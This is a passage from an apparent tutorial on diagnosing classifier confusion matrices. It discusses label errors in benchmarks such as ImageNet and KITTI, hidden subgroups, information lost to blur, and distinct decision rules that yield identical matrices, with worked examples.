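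The first part of that assumption often fails. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) distinguishes label mistakes that occur at random, those that depend only on the class, and those that also depend on the input. If annotators mislabel cats as "object" mainly in dark photographs, darkness predicts that label in the training data. A model that learns this pattern has learned a shortcut from the label noise, so both explanations apply.

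### Wrong and ambiguous test labels

Mistakes in the test labels can create a pattern of apparent errors even if the model makes none. Suppose a perfect model classifies 100 items from each of two classes, but annotators have labelled 10 of the class 1 items as class 2. The row for class 2 then has 110 items, and the model correctly assigns 10 of them to class 1. The matrix makes it look as if the model mistakes class 2 items for class 1, but the annotators made the errors.

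*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that the confusion matrix measured on noisy labels is the product of the clean confusion matrix and the label noise matrix. An analyst who knows how often annotators confuse each pair of classes can therefore recover the model's own error rates, provided the annotators' mistakes and the model's are unrelated within each class.

Labelling mistakes are common even in well-known test sets. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators relabelled the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set with help from AI models. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the images showed objects from more than one class, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. One photograph labelled as a Saharan horned viper showed a sidewinder, a snake that non-experts can barely distinguish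 from it. Two of the classes, "laptop" and "notebook computer", mean the same thing, so a large count in the confusion-matrix cell for that pair need not reflect any mistake.

With the new labels, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose by 5.1 percentage points, while EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet's labels, gained only 0.05. Some of the gain comes from more lenient scoring, because a prediction counts as correct if it matches any of an image's valid labels. But on the 2,763 images whose only valid label differed from the original, GPT-5.4 matched the new label 46% of the time and EVA-02 only 36%. This may be because EVA-02 learned the original annotators' habits from its training labels, as Nakkiran and Bansal's results suggest it could.

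Label errors matter especially under distribution shift, because the new test set may have more of them than the original. Volkov and colleagues looked at images on which two dissimilar models agreed and counted how often the label differed from the models' answer. The rate was 1.7 to 5.8 times as high on six test sets derived from ImageNet as on ImageNet with the new labels. They treat the excess as a lower bound on the number of mislabelled images, which would mean at least 2,861 in ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings. But this assumes that the two models are no more likely to share a mistake on the new images than on ImageNet. That is doubtful for ImageNet-A, which had the largest increase, because its makers chose photographs that fool classifiers.

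Label errors can also depend on a property of the input. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) found that most of the label errors in KITTI, a dataset of driving images, involved small objects. A table of a model's errors by object size could therefore show apparent failures on small objects that are actually errors in the labels.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) identifies three recurring sources of wrong labels in language model benchmarks: the way the benchmark's makers generated or checked the answers, errors copied from older benchmarks, and questions with no single best answer, such as those with duplicate options. Label errors can change which model looks best, according to earlier research cited in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026).

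People can check for labeling errors by relabeling a random sample without seeing the model's answers or the original labels. The sample should include items the model apparently got right, because rechecking only its apparent errors can raise its score but never lower it.

### Hidden subgroups

A class may contain subgroups that the confusion matrix does not record. Suppose a classifier that separates apes from bears recognises 95% of gorillas and 55% of orangutans as apes. If 90% of the apes in the original test set are gorillas, the normalised row for apes is 0.91 and 0.09. If the new data contain equal numbers of gorillas and orangutans, the row becomes 0.75 and 0.25. This change rules out pure label shift, but the classifier's recognition rate for each species is the same as before.

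A subgroup may also be missing from the training data altogether. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) calls this a sub-class shift and gives the example of a classifier applied to kinds of ape that were not in its training data.

In Nakkiran and Bansal's experiment, a classifier labels CIFAR-10 images as animals or objects. Cats are one of the six kinds of animal, so a 30% error rate on cats adds only about 5 percentage points to the error rate for animals as a whole. A two-by-two confusion matrix would not show that the extra errors are all on cats.

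Medical tests have the same problem when the mix of patients changes. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) calculates that the share of correct biopsy recommendations would rise from 29% to 95% if the share of malignant nodules rose from 5% to 70%. It warns that this calculation does not show how the system would perform with a different range of cases. For example, the system might miss more cancers at a hospital that sees more early ones.

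An analyst can check for a change in the mix by labeling the subgroups and calculating a separate row for each, before and after the shift. If those rows stay the same, the change in the mix explains the change in the overall row. If the subgroups are unknown, *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* proposes a method that infers them, assuming that only their frequencies have changed.

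A three-way table with species as the attribute would look much like a table for a shortcut, because the predictions depend on species within the class "ape". But species is part of what makes an animal an ape, and the model may have seen too few orangutans. Adding orangutans to the training data would test that explanation.

### Lost information

Blur or noise can leave only coarse differences between classes, as noise did for Miller and Nicely's listeners. For example, if four equally common classes were two breeds of dog and two models of truck, and the photographs were too blurred to show more than an outline, even the best possible classifier could tell dogs from trucks but could not tell the two breeds or the two models apart. If it guessed at random within each pair, its matrix would have two blocks, its accuracy would be 50%, and its mutual information would be 1 bit out of a possible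 2. If it always chose the same breed and the same truck model, its accuracy and mutual information would be the same, but two columns of its matrix would be empty.

A network can also have trouble with fine distinctions on clear images. Nakkiran and Bansal report that AlexNet chose the correct class from ImageNet's 1,000 classes 56.5% of the time, but correctly identified whether an image showed a dog 98.4% of the time. Many of its errors on dogs must therefore have been confusions between breeds.

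An analyst can test whether the information is missing by training a new model on blurred photographs or asking people to classify them. If either can tell the breeds apart, the original model is failing to use details that survive the blur. If neither can, the blur has probably removed the details needed to distinguish the breeds, although a better model might still find them.

### Different rules with the same matrix

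Even after an analyst rules out all these causes, different rules can produce the same confusion matrix, because each cell counts items without identifying them.

A test set might contain 100 photographs of cats and 100 of dogs. For each animal, half the photographs were taken on grass and half indoors, and each half is split evenly between day and night. One model calls every animal on grass a dog, another calls every animal photographed at night a dog, and both classify the rest correctly. They have the same confusion matrix, with 50 cats misclassified as dogs and no other errors.

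| True class | Predicted cat | Predicted dog |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 50 | 50 |
| Dog | 0 | 100 |

A model that recognised every dog and labelled each cat by coin toss would have the same matrix on average, although its errors would be random. Any rule that mislabels exactly 50 of the 100 cats and no dogs gives this matrix, and there are about 10²⁹ ways to choose those 50. More photographs of the same kind would make the proportions more precise but would not show which rule produced them.

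Recording the background and the time of day for each cat separates the three models.

| Cats | Grass rule: called dog | Night rule: called dog | Coin toss: called dog (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On grass, by day | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 12.5 of 25 |
| On grass, at night | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 12.5 of 25 |
| Indoors, by day | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 12.5 of 25 |
| Indoors, at night | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 12.5 of 25 |

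The grass and night rules give different results only for cats on grass by day and cats indoors at night. If every outdoor photograph had been taken at night and every indoor one by day, both groups would be empty, and the analyst would need new or edited photographs to fill them.
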